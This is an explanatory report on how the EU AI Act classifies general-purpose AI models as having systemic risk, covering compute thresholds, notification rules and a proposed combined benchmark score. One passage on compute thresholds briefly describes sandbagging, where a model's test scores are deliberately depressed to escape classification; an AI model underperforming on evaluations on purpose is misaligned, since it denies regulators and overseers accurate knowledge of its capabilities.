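# What counts as an appropriate method for assessing general-purpose AI capabilities under the EU AI Act

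## What the AI Act says about measuring capabilities

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Most of them concern finished products that use AI, but Chapter V covers the general-purpose AI models that many of those products run on, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The chapter has two tiers of obligations. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives a short list of what every company that puts such a model on the EU market must do: draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Companies with the most capable models must also evaluate them for large-scale risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

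A model's tier depends largely on what it can do. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model belongs in the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, as established with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including indicators and benchmarks. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, does not explain "appropriate". The article names no benchmark, sets no passing score, and has no rule on who runs the test. Its only figure is for the amount of training computation, which supports a presumption about capabilities but does not measure them.

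### The terms

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many other systems or applications. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release. Applying words like "significant" and "competently" requires a judgement about capability, so a company needs some view of what its model can do before applying Article 51. The Act distinguishes the model from a general-purpose AI system, which is a product built on a model. Article 51 classifies the model, although testers usually observe a model running inside a system.

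The provider is the person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether for money or for free. The rules also apply to companies outside the EU, which must appoint a representative in the EU before releasing a model there, according to the amended text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

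Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in the ...". This sets no fixed level, so an unchanged model can meet the definition one year and fall short the next as the most advanced models improve. The word "recorded" implies that somebody has tested those models and kept the results, but Article 3 does not specify whose records count or how many models count as the most advanced.

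The classification exists to address systemic risk. A risk is systemic if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale through the chain of companies and products that use the model, and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

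Article 3 does not define "benchmark" or "indicator". To people who build and test models, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. An example is a few hundred mathematics problems scored by the share of correct answers. "Indicator" is presumably a broader term for any measurable quantity that stands in for capability. On that reading, benchmark scores and training compute are both indicators.

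Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic calculations on real numbers, used to train a model. According to Recital 111 of the AI Act, this total includes the compute used for everything meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the long first phase, in which the model learns from a mass of data), generating synthetic training data, and fine-tuning (later, more specialised training). A recital is a numbered passage in the preamble that gives the legislators' reasons. It guides the reading of the articles but is not binding by itself.

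### How a model enters the upper tier

Article 51(1) gives two ways for a general-purpose model to be classified as having systemic risk. Point (a) covers models that have high-impact capabilities. It requires no prior decision by the Commission, so the provider has to notice that its model meets the condition. Point (b) covers models that the Commission designates, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission on general-purpose models.

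The two routes have different criteria. To designate a model, the Commission must find that it has capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those under point (a), and the recital ties impact to reach in the internal market. A model that scores below the leading models on every test but has a very large number of users could therefore qualify by designation, even though no capability test would identify it.

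Under the capability route, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its provider used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The recital describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", judged by the state of the art when the Act entered into force, and 10^25 as an "initial threshold".

Models above the compute threshold are presumed to be highly capable, but there is no presumption that models below it are not. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and finds that it performs as well as the best models on the market, then on the plain wording of point (a) the model belongs in the upper tier and the company must notify the Commission. But Article 51 does not specify which tests would establish the match, or how close the scores must be. This gap matters most for models like this one, since larger models are already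 presumed to be highly capable because of their compute.

The recital comes closest to a standard for choosing tests. Thresholds, tools and benchmarks for high-impact capabilities should be "strong predictors" of the model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. They could also take into account how the provider will market the model or how many users it may affect. These criteria are demanding, because a benchmark that reliably ranks models by general ability can still be a poor guide to whether any of them is dangerous, and a narrow test of one dangerous skill is weak evidence of generality. The recital gives no guidance on whether a single tool must predict all three or whether a set of tools may predict them together.

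The legislators also acknowledge that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after release, or once the businesses that deploy the model start to work with it. A provider has to classify its model before then, using whatever evidence it has.

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to change the thresholds and "supplement benchmarks and indicators" as technology develops. Delegated acts are binding measures that amend or supplement non-essential parts of an EU law. The duty applies "when necessary", so the Commission has some room to judge when to act. The drafting is a little odd, because the paragraph refers to thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2, but paragraph 1 contains no numerical threshold and the article has no list of benchmarks to supplement. The natural reading is that the legislators expected the Commission to write the missing content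 later.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider whose model meets the capability condition must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks after the model meets it "or it becomes known that it will be met". A company that plans a large training run can work out in advance that it will pass 10^25 FLOP, so its duty to notify may begin before there is a finished model to test. A benchmark score can trigger the duty that early only if the company can forecast the score. The notification must include the information necessary to show that the model meets the condition. If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that no provider has notified it about, it may designate the model as having systemic risk.

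With the notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, although it meets the condition, exceptionally poses no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The burden is on the provider, so if the arguments fall short, the Commission must reject them and the model stays in the upper tier. Read literally, the wording concerns risk and takes the high-impact capabilities as given, so it is not obvious what a low benchmark score would prove.

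The Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII when it designates a model. The recital mentions several of them: the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. Point (e) of the annex adds benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities. Test results can be the only basis for classification under Article 51(1)(a), but in a designation they are one part of what the recital calls an "overall assessment", and a large user base could outweigh a middling score. The Commission can specify and update the criteria by delegated act.

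A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, at the earliest six months after the decision, if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 contains no matching procedure for a model classified as having systemic risk because of its high-impact capabilities. This omission is odd because the Act defines those capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and a model that matched them at its release will usually fall behind within a year or two. The Commission must ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and other confidential information.

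### Three provisions on method

The Act provides for evaluations beyond those used for classification. Article 55 requires the provider of a model in the upper tier to evaluate it, and Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these providers, to run its own evaluations. The Act words its provisions on method differently in each case.

| Provision | Purpose of the evaluation | Who carries it out | Wording on method |
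|---|---|---|---|
| Article 51 | To decide whether a model has high-impact capabilities | Not specified | "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" |
| Article 55 | To identify and mitigate systemic risks | The provider | "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" |
| Article 92 | To check compliance or investigate systemic risks | The AI Office, or independent experts whom the Commission appoints | None; the Commission must set the arrangements in implementing acts |

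Of these, only Article 55 prescribes a particular kind of test. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, the provider's evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Providers may rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard made at the Commission's request) is available. Following that standard then gives them a presumption of conformity as far as the standard covers the duty. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. Article 51 has no equivalent provisions, so it gives a company no code or standard for judging whether its benchmark is "appropriate" for classification.

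Article 92 of the AI Act is mostly about access and procedure. The AI Office must consult the Board, the Act's advisory body of member states, before it evaluates a model. It can then evaluate the model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, if the model is already in the upper tier. The Commission may request access through an API (an interface through which outside software sends requests to the model) or by other technical means, including source code. The AI Office may talk to the provider beforehand about its internal tests and safeguards. Because notification is one of the provider's obligations, the power to check compliance seems to allow the AI Office to test a model to find out whether the provider should have notified it, though the article does not say so explicitly.

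Because the provisions in the table serve different purposes, evidence that is good enough for one may be useless for another. Classification involves comparing many companies' models, so it needs a measure that works the same way for all of them, but the measure can be rough as long as it ranks them correctly. A broad examination-style benchmark might be enough. A provider would learn almost nothing from the same benchmark about whether a malicious user could get the model to help attack a power grid, which is the kind of thing Article 55 requires it to find out. Conversely, a month of adversarial testing might uncover a serious weakness without making it any clearer how the model ranks against its competitors. Compute is the most extreme case, since an estimate of the operations in a training run is enough to raise the presumption in Article 51 but does not count as an evaluation under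 Article 55.

An evaluation by the AI Office also serves to check the provider's own account. If the AI Office only repeated the provider's protocol, it could repeat the provider's mistakes, including any that prompted the evaluation. The results may also have to support coercive steps. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may request mitigation measures where its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level. A test that is adequate for internal risk management, where a false alarm wastes a few days of engineering, might not be strong enough to justify a request that the provider is likely to contest.

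### What classification changes, and from when

Once a model is classified as having systemic risk, its provider must comply with all of Article 55, which covers evaluation, assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, incident reporting, and cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. If the model is open-source, the provider also loses the exemptions it would otherwise have from some of the documentation duties and from the duty to appoint a representative. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, describes an exception under which certain purely internal uses do not count as placing a model on the market, but this exception does not apply to models with systemic risk.

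The obligations for providers have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models that were on the market before that date. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists powers to request information, access a model for evaluation, require risk mitigation, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In the year between those dates, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers, most of whom had signed the voluntary Code of Practice. It says these talks are still its first choice of tool. After two months of enforcement powers, it is hard to tell how often it will use formal evaluations.

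A package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the enforcement date. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not postpone the requirements for general-purpose models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the amending law, leaves Articles 51, 52, 55 and 92 and Annex XIII unchanged, including the phrase about appropriate tools.

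Before July, the Commission could approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it general validity throughout the EU. The legislators removed that power from Article 56. According to recital 41 of the amending law, codes have limited legal effect and do not give a presumption of conformity, so a provider that follows the Code of Practice still has to be able to show that it meets Article 55. The legislators also restated the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts under Article 51(3). That power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects. The Commission can therefore still fill in the benchmarks and indicators without a new law, although either institution can block a delegated act within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time.

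## The view that training compute is the workable test

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), until a delegated act adds benchmarks or other indicators, a provider has to notify the Commission of a model only if it crosses a compute threshold. That threshold is 10^25 FLOP, with a separate one for companies that modify a model with high-impact capabilities. This is narrower than the plain wording of Article 52, because on the Commission's reading a company has no duty to notify it of a model just below the threshold, even if the model matches the best on the market. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them.

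The Commission also uses compute one step earlier, to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. Its guidelines set an indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language, or that generate images or video from text. It chose compute because nobody can write a precise list of the tasks such a model must perform, and because many small companies need something simple to check. It admits that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and it lets capability override the number. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it.

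### Why defenders prefer it

Erben, Negele and colleagues give the fullest defence of training compute as a measure for EU purposes in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025). They wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

Much of their case is about timing. Before there is a model to benchmark, a company that has reserved thousands of chips for a training run knows roughly how many operations they will perform. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers are sufficiently certain of crossing the threshold about one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins. Training a leading model usually takes two to four months, so the regulator can learn of the model well before anyone has a test result.

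Compute is also harder to manipulate than a benchmark score. A company can lower its model's score by training it selectively or prompting it badly, which evaluators call sandbagging, but it cannot cut training compute in the same way without giving up some capability. Large training runs also leave traces outside the company, such as cloud providers' billing records and energy use, so an outsider could check a declared figure without seeing the company's code. These safeguards are limited, because around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues concede that a determined company could split its training across several cloud providers or leave a run unreported. They also warn that any definition of compute gives companies a reason to design systems that comply with its wording while keeping some compute out of the count.

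The argument depends on compute tracking capability, which it does on average. Across 231 language models in a chart that Erben and colleagues reproduce, those with larger training runs were better at predicting the next piece of text, which is what pre-training optimises. The link is weaker for performance averaged over many tasks, and compute does not reliably predict performance on any single task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large training runs, provides a rough measure of the link by estimating compute from benchmark scores. For models with known compute, its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. That error is tolerable for a threshold meant to separate models by powers of ten, but much less so for a model close to the threshold.

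Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the more modest claim, easier to defend, that compute is an initial filter for selecting models for further scrutiny. It acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. Some false alarms are acceptable in a filter if the next check is good and a mistake does little harm. Under the Act, a mistake does burden the provider, because a provider that contests its classification must comply with the upper-tier obligations while the Commission considers its arguments.

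### Counting the operations

For most large language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate. Developers split training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model makes a forward pass to produce a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model). A backward pass then works out how to adjust the parameters and costs about twice as much. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

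Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion, on about 15 trillion.

- Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP
- Llama 3 70B: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The larger model is at almost four times the threshold and the smaller one at less than two-thirds of it. Erben and colleagues' more detailed calculation for the 405B model gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6% from the simple estimate. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the calculation should include only the active ones.

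A provider can also calculate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved in practice. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for the 405B model, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. If the chips ran at 40% of that speed, which is within the usual range, they would need about 67 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

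The Commission accepts any method as long as the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30%. Erben and colleagues had recommended stricter reporting, in which providers would give estimates from both methods and combine them with a geometric mean, because the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average in the models they compared. The Commission's margin is less work for providers, but it makes models near the 10^25 FLOP threshold harder to classify reliably. A provider could in good faith report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that actually took 1.1 × 10^25.

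The formula covers only part of the total. Under the guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with the exceptions below.

| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
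| Training other models whose parameters the provider merges into this one or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and adversarial testing | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Training the "parent" model in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that grade answers | No |

Later training stages count toward a model's compute total, even after release. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it expects the provider to keep monitoring the total. A model can therefore start below the threshold and cross it through updates.

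The rule on synthetic data can determine whether a mid-sized model crosses the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a company trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, one trillion of which were generated by a 405-billion-parameter model. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, so those tokens add 2 × (405 × 10^9) × 10^12, or about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The total rises from 6.3 × 10^24 to 7.1 × 10^24, which is still under the threshold. But if the company generated ten trillion tokens and kept the best tenth, it must count all ten trillion, and the total rises to 1.4 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

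Erben and colleagues would have excluded the compute used to generate most synthetic data from the training total. They considered synthetic data more like a dataset, since a developer can store it and use it to train other models, and an auditor can rarely tell which model generated it. They acknowledged that Recital 111 includes this compute. The Commission followed the recital for private data but excluded the compute for public data, as Erben and colleagues had preferred.

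### Cheaper routes to the same capability

The most serious objection is that developers keep getting the same capability from less compute by improving data, model designs and training methods. As a result, increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold.

Epoch AI's check of its own method suggests that models can perform much better or worse than their training compute would predict. From benchmark scores, it estimated that a Llama 3 model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP had used 2.0 × 10^25, and that Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, trained with 7.9 × 10^24, had used 1.5 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V2 performed like a model with 4.6 times its compute, while the smallest Llama 3 model performed like one with half its compute. These ratios include the error in Epoch's method, so they are only loose evidence about efficiency. Still, the first two models were below the legal threshold and had the scores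 Epoch would expect from models above it.

How fast the required compute falls is much less certain. Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. They believe this outpaced efficiency gains, though with high uncertainty. To measure those gains at the frontier, researchers would have to train very large models repeatedly, changing one thing each time, which is prohibitively expensive. Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator pay for some targeted experiments itself.

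Dramatic results on a single benchmark are a poor guide to general ability. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on synthetic data raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the model's original training compute. Even a model with 125 million parameters reached 63%. Small models like these still seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones.

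How much efficiency gains matter depends on the threshold's purpose. If it is meant to catch every model above a fixed level of capability, it has to be lowered as methods improve, and it will cover more and more old models. If it is meant to find the most advanced models of the day, efficiency is less of a problem, because the companies with the largest training runs can use the same methods and have tended to use the saved compute to train larger models. Erben and colleagues prefer the second aim, which also fits the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities. They would leave the Commission to designate small but unusually capable models. That is a fair legal answer, but the Commission would first need evidence other than training compute to find those models.

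Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "parent", makes the problem worse. The guidelines do not count the parent's training compute towards the student's total, so the total for a student of Llama 3.1 405B would leave out 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that contributed to its capabilities. Erben and colleagues defend leaving out such compute because nobody can work out how much of a parent's training carries over to the student. Even so, a student can be far more capable than its own total indicates.

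Compute spent while a model is in use can also make it more capable. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 work through a problem at length before answering, and they often do better with more computing time. The guidelines count this compute only if it is part of training. Epoch AI thinks that o1 and o3 probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP of training compute, but that the smaller o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably did not. It does not estimate reasoning models' training compute from benchmark scores, because the extra computing time they use to answer may change how scores relate to training compute.

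Erben and colleagues reply that the compute a model uses when it runs is a downstream choice, outside the scope of a threshold for developers. This is less convincing when the developer also runs the service and decides how long the model may think. DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on the stages after pre-training, a shift that Erben and colleagues say they would not have predicted a year earlier. They accept that compute thresholds would stop working if companies stopped training larger base models and instead improved existing ones with little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025.

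Some later training stages already use very little compute. For Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI, Erben and colleagues calculate that one stage of training on preferred and rejected answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the total. The average score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. The overall gain is small, but Erben and colleagues note that such methods can improve particular skills much more, including skills that matter for systemic risk.

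Epoch AI searched for models over the compute threshold in biology, audio generation and game-playing and found none, so a protein-design model such as ESM3 falls below it. A small change to the threshold would not help much, because many specialised scientific models are not general-purpose and Chapter V does not cover them, however dangerous they may be.

### How many models are over the line

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models with an estimated training compute of 10^25 FLOP or more, and another 22 that it thinks are probably below that threshold but could exceed it. Its list stops in mid-2025, and companies have released many large models since then, so the current number must be higher. The list also differs from a list of regulated models, because it includes one that was still in training and does not count versions of the same base model separately.

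Epoch rates only nine of the 33 estimates on the list as high-precision. Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch often infers the compute from benchmark scores, as it did for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For outsiders, the supposedly objective measure therefore sometimes depends on the capability tests it was meant to make unnecessary. Providers have their own records, which is why the Act puts the duty to notify on them.

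Forecasts point to rapid growth in the number of models above 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Projections by Erben and colleagues for dates up to August 2026 had uncertainty ranges running from 25 models to 2,007. A range that wide makes it hard to plan how many staff the AI Office will need.

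### A higher line or a different measure

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They think the current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and they want the regulator to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Only two models on Epoch's mid-2025 list have a numerical estimate above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose figure Epoch calls speculative.

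The higher threshold might not stay selective for long, though. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Its central estimate for 2027 exceeds the number of models that Erben and colleagues want the regulator to examine.

For this reason Erben and colleagues also suggest ways to keep updating the threshold, such as tying it to a fraction of the largest known training run. At a tenth of Grok-3, the largest in mid-2025, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25. A moving threshold fits a relative definition of capability, but a provider could no longer be sure during planning whether its model would exceed it. Leading companies would also have a reason to time their announcements to shift the threshold. Erben and colleagues lean towards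 continuous assessment by an expert body.

France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to a change.

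CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, argues that thresholds based on compute alone depart from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on a particular technique. The threshold is indeed based on the assumption that capability comes mainly from large training runs, and the evidence on distillation and reasoning suggests that this is becoming less true.

The obvious alternatives to a compute threshold also have problems. A threshold based on training cost would measure much the same thing in money, since 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million. Erben and colleagues see little advantage in it, because the price of computation keeps falling and companies could argue over whether to include salaries and failed experiments. A threshold based on benchmark scores would measure capability more directly, but scores depend on how testers prompt the model and are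 not available before training. Erben and colleagues suggest combining a varied set of benchmarks with compute.

### When a provider contests the presumption

The Commission itself considers capability evidence when a provider argues that its model does not belong in the upper tier. Article 52 left unclear what a low benchmark score would prove in such a case. The guidelines clarify that systemic risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without those capabilities does not present it. Providers cannot rely on safeguards at this stage, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk and not as evidence that there is none.

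A provider that contests the presumption should submit the benchmark results it has, or forecasts if the model is not ready. It can base the forecasts on scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller training runs. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. It then considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, taking into account how far the model exceeds the threshold. A provider therefore has an easier case to make for a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than for one at 4 × 10^26.

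A compute estimate can establish the presumption before training starts, but it cannot show whether the finished model matches the most advanced ones. The Commission needs test results for that, and its guidelines do not specify which benchmarks a provider should use or how far the model's scores must fall below those of the leading models.

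## The view that a general capability score should decide

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so one approach is to measure every model on a single scale. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) give the fullest version of this idea in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. Like Erben and colleagues, they wrote as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre (JRC). They would test each model on the same benchmarks, combine its results into one score, and compare that score with the score of a reference model that marks the lower edge of the "most advanced" group.

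The method is designed to determine whether a model has high-impact capabilities as defined in Article 3. The report places the method's suitability for classification under Article 51 outside its scope. It leaves the choice of reference model to the enforcement authority, because that choice depends on law and policy as well as science. The report does not represent the position of the Commission or the JRC.

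### One ability behind many tests

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and the method depends on this. Hobbhahn and colleagues take this from research on scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's training compute to its performance. A developer normally works out a scaling law by training several sizes of the same model. The law applies only to that family of models, since other developers may get more or less performance from the same amount of compute.

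Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) based the scaling laws in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* on existing benchmark results, which is why they call the laws observational. They collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to see how many separate abilities were needed to explain the differences in scores.

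PCA treats each model as a point in a space with one axis per benchmark. If the scores rise and fall together, the points lie close to a line, even in a space with eight axes. The first principal component is the direction in which the points spread out most. A model's position along that direction is a single number, a weighted sum of its benchmark scores. Each later component is the direction at right angles to all the earlier ones that captures the most remaining spread.

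In Ruan and colleagues' data, the first component explained nearly 80% of the variation and the first three about 97%. All the benchmarks contributed to the first component, so they interpreted it as general capability. The second leaned towards reasoning and the third towards programming. Within each family, general capability followed training compute closely:

General capability ≈ a × log(training compute) + b

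The values of a and b differ between model families. A compute threshold ignores these differences, so it treats efficient and wasteful developers alike. A capability score reflects them, and Hobbhahn and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer it, since a model's capability depends heavily on the quality of its training data.

Ruan and colleagues also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent on multi-step tasks from only simpler benchmarks and models weaker than GPT-3.5. This lends some support to treating a general score as one of the "strong predictors" called for in Recital 111, and to the forecasts that a provider may send the Commission when its model is not ready. However, the study dates from May 2024, before reasoning models, and its main analysis covers only pre-trained models with no further training.

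### Choosing the benchmarks

Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmarks that the field already accepts. As a rough guide, a benchmark is accepted if it has more than 100 citations or if developers use it to compare their leading models. Each one should measure a general capability or a skill that the others don't test. The questions should be public so that providers can test their own models, although the authority could keep some test sets hidden. If a benchmark costs more than $1,000 to run or takes a skilled person more than three days, it is probably too expensive, and the authority should choose a subset.

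The benchmark must also not be saturated, which happens when the best models score too close to the ceiling to be distinguished. Hobbhahn and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of its natural ceiling, which is 100% for a test scored by correct answers. The regulator may set a lower ceiling if some answers in the key are wrong.

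They propose six benchmarks:

- **MMLU-Pro:** about 12,000 multiple-choice questions at graduate level in 14 subjects, with ten options each.
- **GPQA-diamond:** 198 multiple-choice science questions, some of which take an expert more than half an hour.
- **MATH-level-5:** the hardest tier of a collection of competition mathematics problems.
- **HumanEval:** short programming exercises.
- **SWE-bench Verified:** faults in real software that the model has to repair. Providers would run 50 of the 500 tasks.
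- **MLE-bench:** machine-learning engineering projects, in a shortened "lite" version.

In the last two tests, the model works as an agent with software tools. Hobbhahn and colleagues think the set needs at least one such test and probably several, but their worked example uses only the other four.

### From test scores to one number

For the example, they ran 33 models on those four benchmarks and processed the results as follows.

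1. They standardised the scores, subtracting the benchmark's average from each one and dividing by a measure of the benchmark's spread. This stops a benchmark with widely scattered scores from dominating the result.
2. They ran the PCA on the standardised scores and kept the weights of the first component.
3. They multiplied each model's standardised scores by those weights and added them up.
4. They took the reference model's total as the threshold.

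Once the averages, spreads and weights are fixed, the first three steps reduce to one formula, into which a provider can put its own results as fractions between 0 and 1:

Score = 2.60 × P + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × M + 1.98 × H − 5.25

P is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, M on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval.

For illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model and got a threshold of 0.99, which is almost 1 only by coincidence. The four benchmarks contribute almost equally to the first component, at 23% to 26% each. Their coefficients differ mainly because scores vary more on some benchmarks than on others.

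Here is the formula applied to two invented models.

| | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score | Against 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 2.05 | Above |
| Model B | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.58 | Below |

For model A, the sum is 1.95 + 1.96 + 1.61 + 1.78 − 5.25 = 2.05. A high score on one benchmark can offset a low score on another, so model B would reach the threshold if only its GPQA-diamond score rose, from 40% to about 53%.

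Nine of the 33 real models are at or above the capability threshold, counting GPT-4o itself. Some results contradict the compute test. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B is under the legal compute threshold but scores 1.11, above GPT-4o. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is at almost four times the compute threshold but scores only 0.52. With GPT-4o as the reference model, the capability score would therefore put Qwen in the upper tier and leave Llama out.

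The regulator would have to publish more decimal places than the study does, because the rounded coefficients give GPT-4o a score of 0.98, just below its own threshold. The regulator could also do without PCA, since Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a simpler version with weights that add up to 1 and come from either a PCA or the regulator's own judgement. In their example, the PCA weights are almost equal. A plain average of the four scores puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o, and a provider or a court could check it in a minute.

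### Filter, test protocol and updates

Most models are far below the threshold, so Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a filter to save the providers of those models the cost of the full set of evaluations. The percentages are illustrative.

1. The provider runs MMLU-Pro. If the model scores below 65%, it does not count as having high-impact capabilities and testing stops.
2. The provider runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the minimum scores are 40% and 45%.
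3. The provider runs the remaining benchmarks, including the expensive agent tests, and calculates the overall score.

On the study's own data, the first step removes 19 of the 33 models. The second removes one more if a model must fail both tests to be removed, or three more if failing either is enough, and the wording allows both readings. Either way, the filter removes none of the nine models at or above the threshold.

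But it would remove DeepSeek-R1 because of a fault in the test. This reasoning model kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer, so it scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro and came third from last overall, behind much weaker models. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge the fault and warn that the table may contain others like it. A regulator that relied on the first step alone would have removed the model without noticing the fault.

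Partly for this reason, they want the regulator to specify exactly how to run each test. On the four question benchmarks, the model would get no worked examples and would reason step by step before answering. The temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary, would be 1. One run would be enough for MMLU-Pro, while the other three scores would each be an average of three runs. In the agent tests, the model would have a command line, a Python tool and an editing tool. A better set-up might get better results from a model, but they accept this because they only need to compare models.

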